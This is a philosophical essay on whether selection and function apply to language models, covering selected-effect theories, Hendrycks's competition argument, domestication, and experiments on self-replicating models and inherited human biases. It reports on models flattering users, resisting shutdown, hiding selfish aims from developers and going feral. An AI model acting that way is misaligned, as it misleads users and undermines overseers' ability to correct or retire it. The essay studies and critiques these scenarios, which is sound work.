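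Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that ChatGPT often fails to notice its own mistakes until somebody asks. This is weak evidence, because they themselves report that developers now often build self-evaluation into models trained to reason. Their claim that the standard of success comes from outside the model is stronger. But a zebra's stripes were also useful because of something outside the zebra, the biting flies in its environment.

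The larger difficulty is that something can have adaptations without being an agent. A virus particle has no metabolism and cannot repair itself, so it is not an agent by the standard that makes a bacterium one. Its surface proteins are still adaptations, because viruses whose proteins bound to host cells better left more copies. Whether a trait is an adaptation depends on its history of selection.

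### Functions as selected effects

Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander define function by this history. The *selected-effect function* of a part is the past effect that explains why the part is there. Zebra stripes have the function of deterring flies if zebras have them because striped ancestors were bitten less and reproduced more. A nose helps people breathe and holds up their glasses, but only the breathing explains why people have noses. A broken arm keeps its function because the break does not change the arm's history. The theory can therefore explain malfunction more easily than organisational theories can.

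Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, uses a recent definition by the philosopher Artiga. The definition requires heredity, variation and differences in reproduction, much as Lewontin's conditions do, and adds that the effect must have helped cause the reproductive success. A circuit in a network meets something like this last condition, since training kept it for its effect on the error, but it fails the others because nothing in an ordinary training run reproduces.

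Millikan also thinks that something without a selection history of its own can have a *derived* function, if a mechanism produced it as a means of carrying out the mechanism's own function. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff reports the complaint that Millikan's theory cannot give functions to new biological traits without this idea. Developers use a training program to make networks that predict text well, so a circuit that the program produced for this purpose could have the derived function of helping to predict text. But that function would come from the developers' purposes, and a critic who wants purposes that belong to the model would not accept it.

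Two standard objections to selected-effect theories also matter for networks. The first, which Mossio and colleagues raise, is that these theories define a part's function by the system's past, and so separate it from what the part does now and from the system's present organisation. The second comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, retold in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), in which a freak event produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. The copy has no ancestors, so on selected-effect theories its heart has no function, and on theories that derive meaning from function, its thoughts are about nothing.

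The network version would be a set of randomly generated weights that happened to match those of a trained chatbot. It would flatter people in the same way, but its flattery would have no function. A defender can accept this result, because a function explains why a part exists, and the parts of the random network exist by luck.

### Garson's extension

The philosopher Justin Garson thinks it is arbitrary to require reproduction. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) argues that a part can acquire a function by lasting longer than its rivals, even if it never copies itself. This would remove one obstacle to applying the analogy to networks, whose circuits last or disappear but do not reproduce.

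Garson's main evidence is that synapses, the connections between nerve cells, displace one another. In experiments in the 1960s, researchers covered one eye of newborn kittens. Over the next few months, most cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye, and they stayed that way after the cover came off. The synapses from the open eye must have driven out the others. Disuse alone cannot explain the change, because kittens with both eyes covered kept cells that responded to both. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses have the function of carrying visual information, because doing so led the brain to retain them.

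Under Hebb's rule, a nerve cell that often activates another forms a stronger connection with it. Garson holds that this rule alone creates no new functions, because it strengthens connections without making them compete. Whether connections compete matters for gradient descent, which also strengthens them.

A pebble beach shows why Garson needs a further restriction. Soft rocks wear away sooner than hard ones, but nobody thinks hardness is there *for* resisting waves. Garson replied at first that the rocks do not form a population because they do not affect one another. Neander then suggested a pile in which the harder rocks grind down the softer ones. Garson answered that each member of a population must affect many of the others, whereas in a pyramid of ten rocks only 18 of the 45 pairs touch. Critics responded with the counterexamples of rockfalls and rock tumblers, in which the stones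 collide freely.

In a later paper, Garson changed the definition to require that members of a population be of the same type and affect one another's prospects through their use of common resources. Animals around a pool form a population because each can make the water easier or harder for the others to reach. Colliding rocks are excluded because they do not use common resources.

A circuit that gradient descent kept meets part of this definition, because it was kept for lowering the error. It also needs rivals, which *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) locates inside the network. The random starting weights contain many faint patterns, and gradient descent strengthens the useful ones and weakens the rest. These patterns supply the population that seemed to be missing from a single training run, although gradient descent also builds circuits that had no trace in the starting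 weights.

The rivals must then share a resource. Suppose two circuits can each raise a model's score for "Paris" after the words "The capital of France is". The gradient pushes each circuit's output upward with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for "Paris". When $p$ is 0.20, the push is 0.80. If one circuit develops faster and raises $p$ to 0.95, the push on the other falls to 0.05. If training also shrinks all weights a little at each step, the slower circuit may disappear.

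The remaining error thus acts somewhat like a limited supply, which one circuit can use up before the other gets to it. The comparison is imperfect because a network can keep two circuits for the same job, whereas a rat's muscle fibres are each connected to several nerve cells at birth but to only one two weeks later. Circuits that serve unrelated predictions and share no weights may hardly affect each other, which puts them closer to Hebb's rule. On Garson's theory, some circuits in a trained network could therefore have functions and others not, and researchers would have to find out case by case whether a circuit displaced a rival. Garson offers the theory for biology and does not claim that it covers artefacts.

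The philosopher Brandon Conley objects to the whole extension. He thinks the problem with rocks arose when Garson dropped the requirement of reproduction, and that Millikan's derived functions can already account for synapses. Garson replies that the older theory has a similar problem, because under certain conditions clay crystals can undergo a form of natural selection, yet nobody thinks a crystal that fails to split has malfunctioned.

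### Play-Doh, WD-40 and the gene's-eye view

If training does give a model a function, pretraining would seem to make it only a next-token predictor. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) use the examples of two household products to argue that later training changes this.

Grzankowski and colleagues hold that a new use changes a thing's function only if people also optimise the thing for that use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children started to play with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40 was developed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the maker seems to have left the basic formula largely alone, so on their view it is still a water displacer. Chatbots are more like Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions, give advice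 and satisfy users.

In both examples the makers intended what they optimised. Flattery in GPT-4o is a harder case because OpenAI did not want it, yet the company's account suggests that its reward signals strengthened it. Flattery was part of GPT-4o's purpose if optimisation determines a thing's purpose, but a defect if its makers' intentions do. Grzankowski and colleagues speak of things "designed or selected" to do something, which leaves the question open.

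Their second argument draws on the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams set out in 1966 and Richard Dawkins made popular. It holds that selection acts only on genes. Grzankowski and colleagues object that genes work only as parts of integrated genomes. Some genetic elements spread by making extra copies of themselves while disrupting the genome that contains them, and a biologist has to look at both levels to understand this. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished *replicators*, the units that get copied, from *interactors*, the units whose interactions with their environment determine which replicators succeed.

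Calling a chatbot "just a next-token predictor" is a similar mistake, in their view, because it describes how the model assembles a reply but leaves out the reply's structure. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why only the second can tell you how to whisk an egg. The explanation has to refer to the networks of association between words that each model has learned. They add that reinforcement learning resembles selection in a population, which gives the comparison some mathematical basis.

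Someone who says that a language model "just" predicts the next token can accept nearly all of this. Predicting the next token from several pages of text takes a great deal of information about sentences and topics, and the two models differ because of what each had to predict. Defenders of the gene's-eye view likewise never denied that organisms exist. They were making a claim about the level at which selection acts, and the corresponding question for a language model is what gets scored in training. Pretraining scores each token separately, while reinforcement learning can score a whole reply. The parallel is therefore a stronger argument against the "just" for chatbots than for base models.

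### Malfunction, error and what matters to the model

Suppose a circuit normally helps a model keep a correct answer but stops working when the user writes in capital letters. On a selected-effect theory that gives the circuit a function, directly or by derivation, this is a malfunction in the strict sense. On an organisational theory, the circuit has no function in the model, so it can fail only by its users' standards, as a toaster can.

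The same choice affects whether a network can be wrong about the world. Some philosophers explain representation by function, an approach called *teleosemantics*. On this view, a state in a toad's brain represents flies because toads with such states caught more flies. If a pellet triggers that state, the toad misrepresents the pellet as a fly. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends this approach to language models, on the grounds that training is a form of artificial selection.

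Even if that is right, the score may set the wrong standard. Suppose the training text often repeats the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains. A circuit that predicts the myth lowers the error, which is what pretraining kept it for, so it does not fail at its function when it produces the falsehood. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) makes the general point that next-token prediction seems inadequate as a source of norms about the world, and looks to training on human feedback instead. If raters check facts and mark false replies down, a circuit can acquire a function that it fails to perform when it produces a falsehood. But if raters reward replies that agree with them, whether or not those replies are true, a false reply can still meet the standard.

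*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also uses training history to determine what counts as success. Pretraining and post-training can then set conflicting standards. Garson accepts such conflicts in biology. For example, the brain's reward system evolved to pursue food and sex, but through learning it can gain the function of pursuing cocaine. Similarly, pretraining might keep a circuit because it predicted correct answers, and post-training might give that circuit the function of abandoning them when a user objects. Giving in would then meet the post-training standard but fail the pretraining one.

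None of this implies that anything matters to the model. Garson calls functions normative only in the sense that a part can fail to perform them, which he says has nothing to do with values. A part's function need not benefit the organism either. Garson suspects, for example, that selfish DNA, which copies itself around the genome, can acquire functions even though it may do its host no good.

Organisational and enactive theories come closer to what people mean by "mattering", because they base standards on what a system needs to continue. But Mossio and colleagues find the basis for such standards even in a candle flame, which must burn in a certain way or go out, and few people would say that going out is bad for the flame. Barandiaran and Almendros require much more and find that language models lack it.

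On a selected-effect theory, a circuit could have the function of preventing shutdown if training kept it because it had that effect, even if shutdown didn't matter to the model. The circuit would make the model just as hard to turn off whether or not shutdown mattered to it.

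## Selection among models rather than within training

An ordinary training run has no competing individuals, but the market for language models comes closer to having them. Developers copy and modify some models, then release some of the results and abandon others, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. On this view, a training run is like the growth of one organism, and evolution takes place between models.

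Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, takes this position. He calls gradient descent within a single run "developmental optimisation". What evolves, in his account, are finished models and *model lineages*, lines of models in which later ones take over weights, data or design from earlier ones. He maps the biological terms as follows:

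| In biology | In Dalla Riva's mapping |
|---|---|
| Organism | A trained model whose weights no longer change |
| Population | All existing models and their variants |
| Fitness | Performance on benchmarks that cover many tasks |
| Reproduction | Further training of a model (*fine-tuning*), training a new model on an old one's output (*distillation*), or training the next generation |
| Mutation | Changes to the network's design, the mix of training data or the post-training |
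| Gene transfer between lineages | Techniques that spread from one laboratory to another |

According to Dalla Riva, a population of models evolves by natural selection if it meets Lewontin's conditions: successors inherit much of their parents' structure, lineages differ, and models that do well in use are more likely to become the basis for new ones. The success must be that of the whole model.

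The boundary between growth and reproduction is partly a convention. Fine-tuning counts as reproduction in this mapping, although it uses the same gradient descent as the earlier training run. One organism also becomes two if a developer saves a copy of the model halfway through a run and trains it in two directions.

When the population consists of whole models, the covariance term of the Price equation now covers the choice of which models to keep and build on, and the second term covers everything that training changes between parent and successor. Suppose three equally common models flatter users in 10%, 20% and 30% of their replies, and have relative fitnesses of 0.7, 1 and 1.3 because users like flattery. Selection alone raises the average from 20% to 22%. If developers then train every successor to flatter 5 percentage points less often than its parent, the average falls to 17%. A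 trait can therefore become rarer even when selection among models favours it.

Emmanuel Chemla and Ryan Nefdt argued in 2024 that language models are optimised both by training and by researchers, who try many designs and keep those that work. Chemla and Nefdt compare this second process to natural selection in a species. Their argument adds a long search for designs to van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's reasons for objecting that a model's mastery of grammar proves little about children.

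Dalla Riva demonstrated both levels at once in very small models trained on program code. Each model was trained only to predict the next token, but a heritable "recipe" set the share of its training code that contained brackets. He then tested whether code with correctly paired brackets was more predictable to each model than code with shuffled ones. Models scored near zero (−0.002) when none of their training code contained brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did and 0.78 when all of it did. When he let models with higher scores leave more offspring, the average share of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89 in 25 generations. Selection among models had changed what they learned, although no training run rewarded them for pairing brackets.

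In this experiment Dalla Riva decided what counted as fitness and kept it constant. He thinks his assumptions are more plausible in laboratory populations like this one than in commercial markets. He is not very concerned that engineers design improvements deliberately or borrow them from rivals, since that only speeds up the search. The theory fails if the tasks change too quickly, if a model's fitness depends heavily on which other models are present, or if engineers change what the models are selected for.

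### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that commercial and military competition will meet Lewontin's conditions, with bad results for people. AI systems will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. They will resemble their predecessors because developers reuse weights, or at least designs, datasets and training environments. Some will also spread faster than others, which is what Hendrycks means by fitness. He compares this to web browsers, where Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome and Microsoft then built Internet Explorer's successor on the technology behind Chrome.

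Hendrycks then argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last. Similarly, suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable and hard to detect. Competitors then have a reason to copy them. A system is also likely to last longer if people find it inconvenient to switch off.

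Flattery fits this argument well because it can make a product seem useful, and a product that seems useful spreads even if it isn't. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could spread, and gives sycophancy as an example.

His notion of selfishness is very broad, however. It covers any behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, with or without intent, and he says it often applies when an AI system takes over somebody's job. By that standard, many ordinary machines have been selfish. So it is fairly easy to show that competition favours "selfish" systems, but much harder to show that it favours systems that resist human control.

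Hendrycks's historical evidence has a similar gap, since it suggests that developers will give up transparency for performance but does not show that AI systems became more inclined to preserve themselves or seek power. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves to play, and language models acquired abilities their developers had not expected.

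### Darwinian spaces and domestication

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. In their view, Hendrycks defines selection to cover every kind, including a breeder's, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between blind selection and breeding because it makes little theoretical difference in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but greatly affects which traits result.

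They rely on the idea of *Darwinian spaces* from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book. Godfrey-Smith places a process along several dimensions rather than asking only whether it is natural selection. The dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes between variants, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Populations that score well on all of them are paradigm cases of natural selection. An empire that outgrows its rivals without having offspring is a marginal case, and so are most computer viruses, which multiply but do not vary.

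AI systems differ from the paradigm cases in several ways. Laboratories borrow one another's ideas, so lineages mix, although this also happens in bacteria, which exchange genes. New models can differ greatly from old ones, and engineers can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich consider the most important difference to be that people with some foresight choose which systems to continue. Dalla Riva treats directed engineering as harmless because he asks whether a population will get better at a given set of tasks, whereas Boudry and Friederich ask who sets the tasks.

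They therefore propose domestication as a closer parallel. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. Competition between those dogs was as ruthless as in the wild, but it favoured obedience. Likewise, people decided which AI systems to develop and release, whereas GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself with slight variations. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

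Market competition need not make a technology more dangerous either. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer over the decades. Airlines compete on safety because passengers avoid those with a bad record, and regulators add to the pressure to be safe.

But passengers hear about crashes, whereas users and regulators can miss a fault in a model. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that human breeders can act only on "external and visible characters". They reply that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genetics, and that working without that knowledge does not create selection for selfishness. That is true, but one of their examples points to another danger. Breeding potatoes for other qualities has often produced poisonous varieties by reactivating a dormant gene. Domestication can therefore produce a harmful trait as a by-product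 even when it prevents selection for that trait.

A model that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich object that this scenario assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. For natural selection to be responsible, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The objection works against Hendrycks's explanation of where selfish aims come from, but it does not rule out a model that acquired them in another way. Boudry and Friederich say their argument leaves other scenarios of AI deception open.

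Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems could become feral, like domestic animals that escape and breed without human control. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money, Boudry and Friederich would expect much the same selfishness and resistance to shutdown that Hendrycks predicts. But they think that even then, sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

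### How close AI is to going feral

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may emerge soon. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to a press release from HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, they expect such evolution to be fast because AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Müller and colleagues therefore want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete, centralised human control.

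Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the selection of current systems still resembles breeding rather than natural selection in an ecosystem. Tierra is an example of an ecosystem, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and arms races emerged there without anybody selecting for them. Müller and colleagues see a step towards such an ecosystem in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which stores an archive of coding agents, has a language model write new versions of them and tests the results. Boudry points out that its human designers chose the tests, and that success on those tests largely determines which agents are used to produce new versions.

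Müller and colleagues also doubt the comparison with livestock. Farmers select for milk or wool, which has little effect on whether they can control the animal, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which human control depends on. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any human player without making them harder to control. This comparison is weak by his own earlier standard. He and Friederich wrote that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, but they expect more advanced systems to have one.

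Another dispute is over how many selectors there are. When a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of users can copy and alter it, and Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Even if the original developer selected for docility, platforms may select for engagement and criminals for usefulness in attacks. Boudry compares these users to the many farmers who shaped medieval crops with no central plan. He argues that because their tastes differ, all lineages are less likely to end up with the same selfish traits. If a platform breeds an addictive chatbot, the harm comes from the platform's wish for profit.

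This reply correctly explains whose purposes the selection serves. It is less reassuring about the result, because many breeders acting separately can produce something none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge such collective effects in markets.

Both sides expect that any systems that became feral would be hard to eliminate. Müller and colleagues compare trying to eliminate them to using antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry expects a long arms race without a final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. But most computer viruses do not vary on their own, and people write the new ones, so their history is limited evidence about programs that would evolve by themselves.

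### Language models that copy themselves

Could a language model reproduce and evolve without developers? Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested this directly. A model that copies its own file of weights makes a perfect copy, which gives selection nothing to work on. Hintze therefore gave small models a *genome*, a string of text that serves both as a program and as training data. The cycle has three steps:

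1. A controlled environment called "the box" runs the genome as a program, which builds a new network.
2. The program trains this network to reproduce the genome.
3. The box prompts the trained model, which writes the genome out from memory. Any mistakes are mutations, and the result is the next generation's genome.

A commercial model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the first working genome. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest failed to reproduce, because almost any mistake in program code breaks the program. Hintze then added comments, which the models copy but which have no effect when the program runs. A misspelling in one comment passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring, so harmless mutations could be inherited.

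To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze started a population of 100 from a poor copier. Every model received the same amount of compute, so those that used less of it to copy themselves had more left for offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies among offspring rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations that disabled genes accounted for the change: the first made the network wider, and the second made it learn faster. Hintze did not score the models on anything else, so this was close to blind selection, though in one small population. Earlier, when he chose parents only by how fast they copied, a mutant that barely trained its network took over. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

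Hintze followed longer evolution in single lineages, testing several offspring at each step and continuing with the best. One genome included a table of 64 letters that steered a simulated agent, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Selection acted only on the agent's score, which started near chance and was perfect after 107 steps. The table adapted this well because part of the program varied its letters while leaving the rest of the genome mostly intact.

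Whatever did not affect selection drifted. A short story included in one genome lost words and shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. In another lineage, 26 of 100 lines of facts mutated. In the block-catching lineage, where selection did not depend on the resources used for copying, a mutation doubled them. Where selection did depend on them, they fell more than 20,000-fold, and the network lost its attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate each token to earlier ones. Copying a fixed string does not require attention.

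Commercial lineages should be less prone to this kind of loss. Their developers usually train each new generation on human text again, which can restore a trait even if nobody selected for it. If a habit persists across several generations of chatbots, that is therefore weak evidence that selection among models maintained it.

In another series of experiments, the models passed their weights directly to their offspring, with random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. Their average score on the block-catching task rose from 50% to only 57–60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, and twelve stopped evolving because a mutation had disabled the line of code that altered the weights. Models with this defect spread because all their offspring worked.

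Finally, Hintze tried the method on a real but small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights. The parent generated text, and a new network learned from it. After training on 2 billion tokens, which took about two days on a data-centre chip, the offspring copied the genome almost perfectly. On standard tests, however, it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Producing a population of 100 better-trained offspring would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

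Hintze concludes that large models are "not on this path". Copying by teaching is expensive and loses knowledge, while copying weights favours exact copies, which do not evolve. Models small enough to copy by teaching also cannot write a working genome. The smallest model that could write one had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. Cheaper computing may remove part of this obstacle. Hintze did not test a method in which a model copies its weights and then trains the copy on data that it inherits and varies. Developers already make many new models by copying weights and training them further, but they choose the data and decide which copies to keep.

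### Which behaviours this selection could explain

Selection among models could explain traits that users and developers notice and like, such as following instructions, writing good code, keeping a polite tone and refusing dangerous requests. But a popular trait was selected this way only if developers built on earlier versions because those versions had it.

Selection among models could favour flattery or work against it. It worked against flattery when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update because its flattery was conspicuous. Milder flattery may please users without their recognising it, and could then help a model to spread. Boudry lists sycophancy among the results of the pressure to make AI systems obliging. To confirm that mild flattery helps models spread, researchers would have to compare lineages and separate the effect of flattery from the effects of price, speed and ability.

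Selection among models has also had few rounds in which to build anything complicated. Hintze's 64-letter table took 107 rounds of selection, with 20 candidates in each, and commercial lineages have gone through far fewer generations of major models. Developers can choose between complex behaviours that training has produced, but their choices alone are unlikely to have built such a behaviour step by step.

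Selection among models cannot yet produce a drive to survive or multiply against human wishes, because people still decide which models have successors. If a current model resists shutdown, the cause is probably something other than this kind of selection. A borderline case would arise if users became so attached to one chatbot that its developer kept it running and gave its successors the same personality. People would still be doing the selecting, but the trait they favoured would also make the model harder to retire.

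## The case that models take adaptive behaviour from human writing

The people who wrote a model's training text descend from people who survived long enough to have children, and they wrote a lot about danger, rivals, family and death. A model that predicts their writing well will reproduce much of the behaviour it describes. If a chatbot dwells on threats, natural selection may therefore be part of the explanation, even though it acted on humans, not on the model.

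On this account, selection gave people certain preferences and fears, these shaped what people wrote and passed on, and models learned the resulting patterns from that writing. The account can fail at each step, because some habits in the text are customs rather than adaptations, people do not always write as they behave, and post-training can alter what a model learned from text. The account is compatible with the view that training is a kind of selection, because human evolution helps explain why the text contained the patterns that training kept.

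### Retold stories

Psychologists study how stories change by having people retell them in a chain, as in the game of telephone. People tend to keep some kinds of content and lose others. One proposed evolutionary explanation is that overlooking a threat usually does more harm than overlooking something good, and that it is useful to remember who is involved with whom in one's own group.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, took the material from five such experiments and gave it to ChatGPT. They asked the chatbot to shorten a story, omitting information if necessary, then gave it its own summary with the same instruction, and stopped after three rounds. They ran five chains per experiment and measured how much of each kind of content survived. ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people had:

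| Content that ChatGPT favoured | Compared with | Estimated advantage in the share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Threats (a running shoe can cause sprained ankles) | Other statements about the product | 52 percentage points |
| Social information (a student's affair with a professor) | Nonsocial information (the student overslept) | 32 points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| Negative, social or biologically strange details in invented creation myths | Other details in the myths | 8 points |
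| Behaviour that fits gender stereotypes | Behaviour that does not | 6 points |

ChatGPT also resolved most ambiguous details negatively. In one story a man takes an old woman's bag, which could be either help or theft.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that evolution cannot have given a language model such biases directly. But generations of people with these biases decided which stories to remember and repeat, so the surviving writing already favours this content, and a model trained on it will too. Two small differences between ChatGPT's results and people's fit this argument. People retained gossip and ordinary social information equally well, while ChatGPT retained more of the gossip. Early in the chain, people also kept more of the content that contradicted stereotypes, whereas ChatGPT favoured stereotypes from the first summary. A person's bias can arise in attention, memory or the choice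 of what to tell, but Acerbi and Stubbersfield think a model's bias can come only from its training material.

The experiments show that ChatGPT's choices resemble people's, but they don't show where the resemblance comes from, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield did not vary the training text. The largest effect also has a simpler explanation. The statements about the shoe were meant to help a friend who wanted to buy it, and a warning about sprained ankles is more useful to a buyer than most other details, so a good summary would keep it even if the writer had no special interest in threats. This explanation is less convincing for the student's affair.

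*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a discussion of methods for studying cultural evolution, uses the result in the opposite direction, as a sign that biases seen in the laboratory also operate in real human culture. This inference assumes that the model got its biases from human writing, so it can't also be evidence for that assumption.

No direct replication with a recent model seems to exist yet. The closest study, *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), used Gemini 3.0 Flash and chains of 100 steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about changing jobs, each expressing a different emotion, and told the model at each step to pass on the important parts. At the end, another model classed 96% of the anxious posts as anxious and 94% of the angry ones as angry, but only 4% of the disgusted ones as disgusted.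 All three negative emotions drifted towards neutral, while joy and hope stayed strongly positive. When Ghafouri and Ferrara then asked for a version for a human reader, the share of anxious posts that read as anxious fell to 27%, and most of the rest became hopeful.

This drift is the opposite of what a simple negativity bias would produce. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that training for helpfulness taught the model to present things positively to people. However, good and bad events did not compete for space in one story in their posts, so they tested a slightly different bias. Perez et al. (2025), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, found that chains of language models also drift more strongly towards preferred forms when the instructions are open-ended.

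### Human biases that models share, lack or reverse

If models pick up human tendencies from text, they should show many of them, including some that psychologists attribute to evolved mechanisms. One example comes from the Wason selection task. A person sees four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7 and has to say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, and most people get it wrong. They do much better with a rule of the same form about who may drink beer. Some psychologists explain the difference by an evolved ability to reason about social rules.

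*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports similar effects in language models, though nobody had built such a mechanism into them. One explanation it considers is that the models copied the faulty reasoning in human writing. If so, they may have the behaviour without the ability that is supposed to cause it in people. But a model might also do better on familiar subjects because knowing what usually happens helps it predict text. The same could be true of people, so the result gives some reason to doubt that the human effect requires a special evolved ability.

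Other human tendencies carry over to models less consistently. People tend to find a claim more believable after seeing it repeatedly. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure* (2026) tested models for this tendency by repeating claims in a simulated news feed, and only Gemma-3-4b-it clearly showed it. GPT-5-nano did not give claims higher truth ratings when they were repeated, and was mildly sceptical of repeated content. Both models had presumably learned from large amounts of human writing, so differences in the choice of text or in later training must also affect whether a model shows the tendency.

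The result that is hardest to explain by simple inheritance is how models respond to winning and losing money. In standard experiments, people making choices weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine chatbots how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12. Eight rated gains as more intense than equal losses, whereas people who did the same task rated the two about equally. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the very top of the scale and losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. When the models chose between gambles and sure amounts, they weighed losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times as heavily as gains. A base model also rated gains more strongly than losses, so post-training is unlikely to be the only cause.

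One could still defend inheritance by pointing out that models learn from what people write, which may differ from how people choose or feel. Perhaps people write enthusiastically about small winnings and rarely mention small losses. Comparing how people write about the two would test this. Without such a test, the defence is too easy to make, because almost any model behaviour could be attributed to some unexamined pattern in the training text.

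### Copying a pattern, playing a character or learning a skill

The most modest version of the claim that models get their behaviour from human writing is that they copy surface patterns, doing what people in the text do whether or not it makes sense. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, looked for such copying in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people prefer, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount of 10 or less in one currency and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. The models took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency that people preferred.

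In the next experiment, the models read that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anybody would choose the larger amount if the two currencies were worth the same, so this preference is not evidence that people like Tenits more. The models favoured Tenits anyway. In the first experiment, however, their preference for the popular currency was much weaker when the sure amount was only 5, half the lottery's average value. Copying therefore explains part of the behaviour, and some sensitivity to value explains the rest.

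Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. The models showed more loss aversion when the summary reported more of it in people, even though the papers described it as a bias. But the instructions told the models to use only the information provided, so they may just have been following that instruction. In all these experiments, the prompt described the human behaviour, so the results show that models readily copy descriptions in a prompt. This makes similar copying during pretraining plausible but does not demonstrate it.

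In a second version of this case, the model plays a character. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 describing chatbots in terms of role-play, and illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object at the start, but a chatbot need not have settled on one. Rerunning its final answer several times may produce a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies. Similarly, a chatbot that writes "I don't want to die" may be playing a character who would say this, and might just as well have played another.

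In this version, human evolution shaped the characters, and post-training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the model's usual role. This fits Moskvoretskii and colleagues' finding that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and persist through post-training.

A model that plays characters should behave differently when the character changes. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish personas and had it play two economic games. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide money with another. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate, and each does better in any single round by refusing. The personas changed the model's behaviour roughly as their descriptions suggested, and the effect was clearer in the dictator game. In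 the repeated game, there was some evidence that cooperative personas adjusted to the other player's behaviour. The same weights produced both generous and selfish play, so neither is good evidence of a fixed, inherited preference. A trait that stayed the same across characters would count against this version.

In the most ambitious version of the argument, predicting text requires abilities like those of the people who wrote it. To predict what a character in a story will say next, it helps to work out what the character wants and to separate what has happened from what the character knows. Training rewards only the prediction, but these abilities develop because they improve it. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, calls this indirect acquisition and compares it to evolution, where walking and flying arose because they helped organisms to reproduce.

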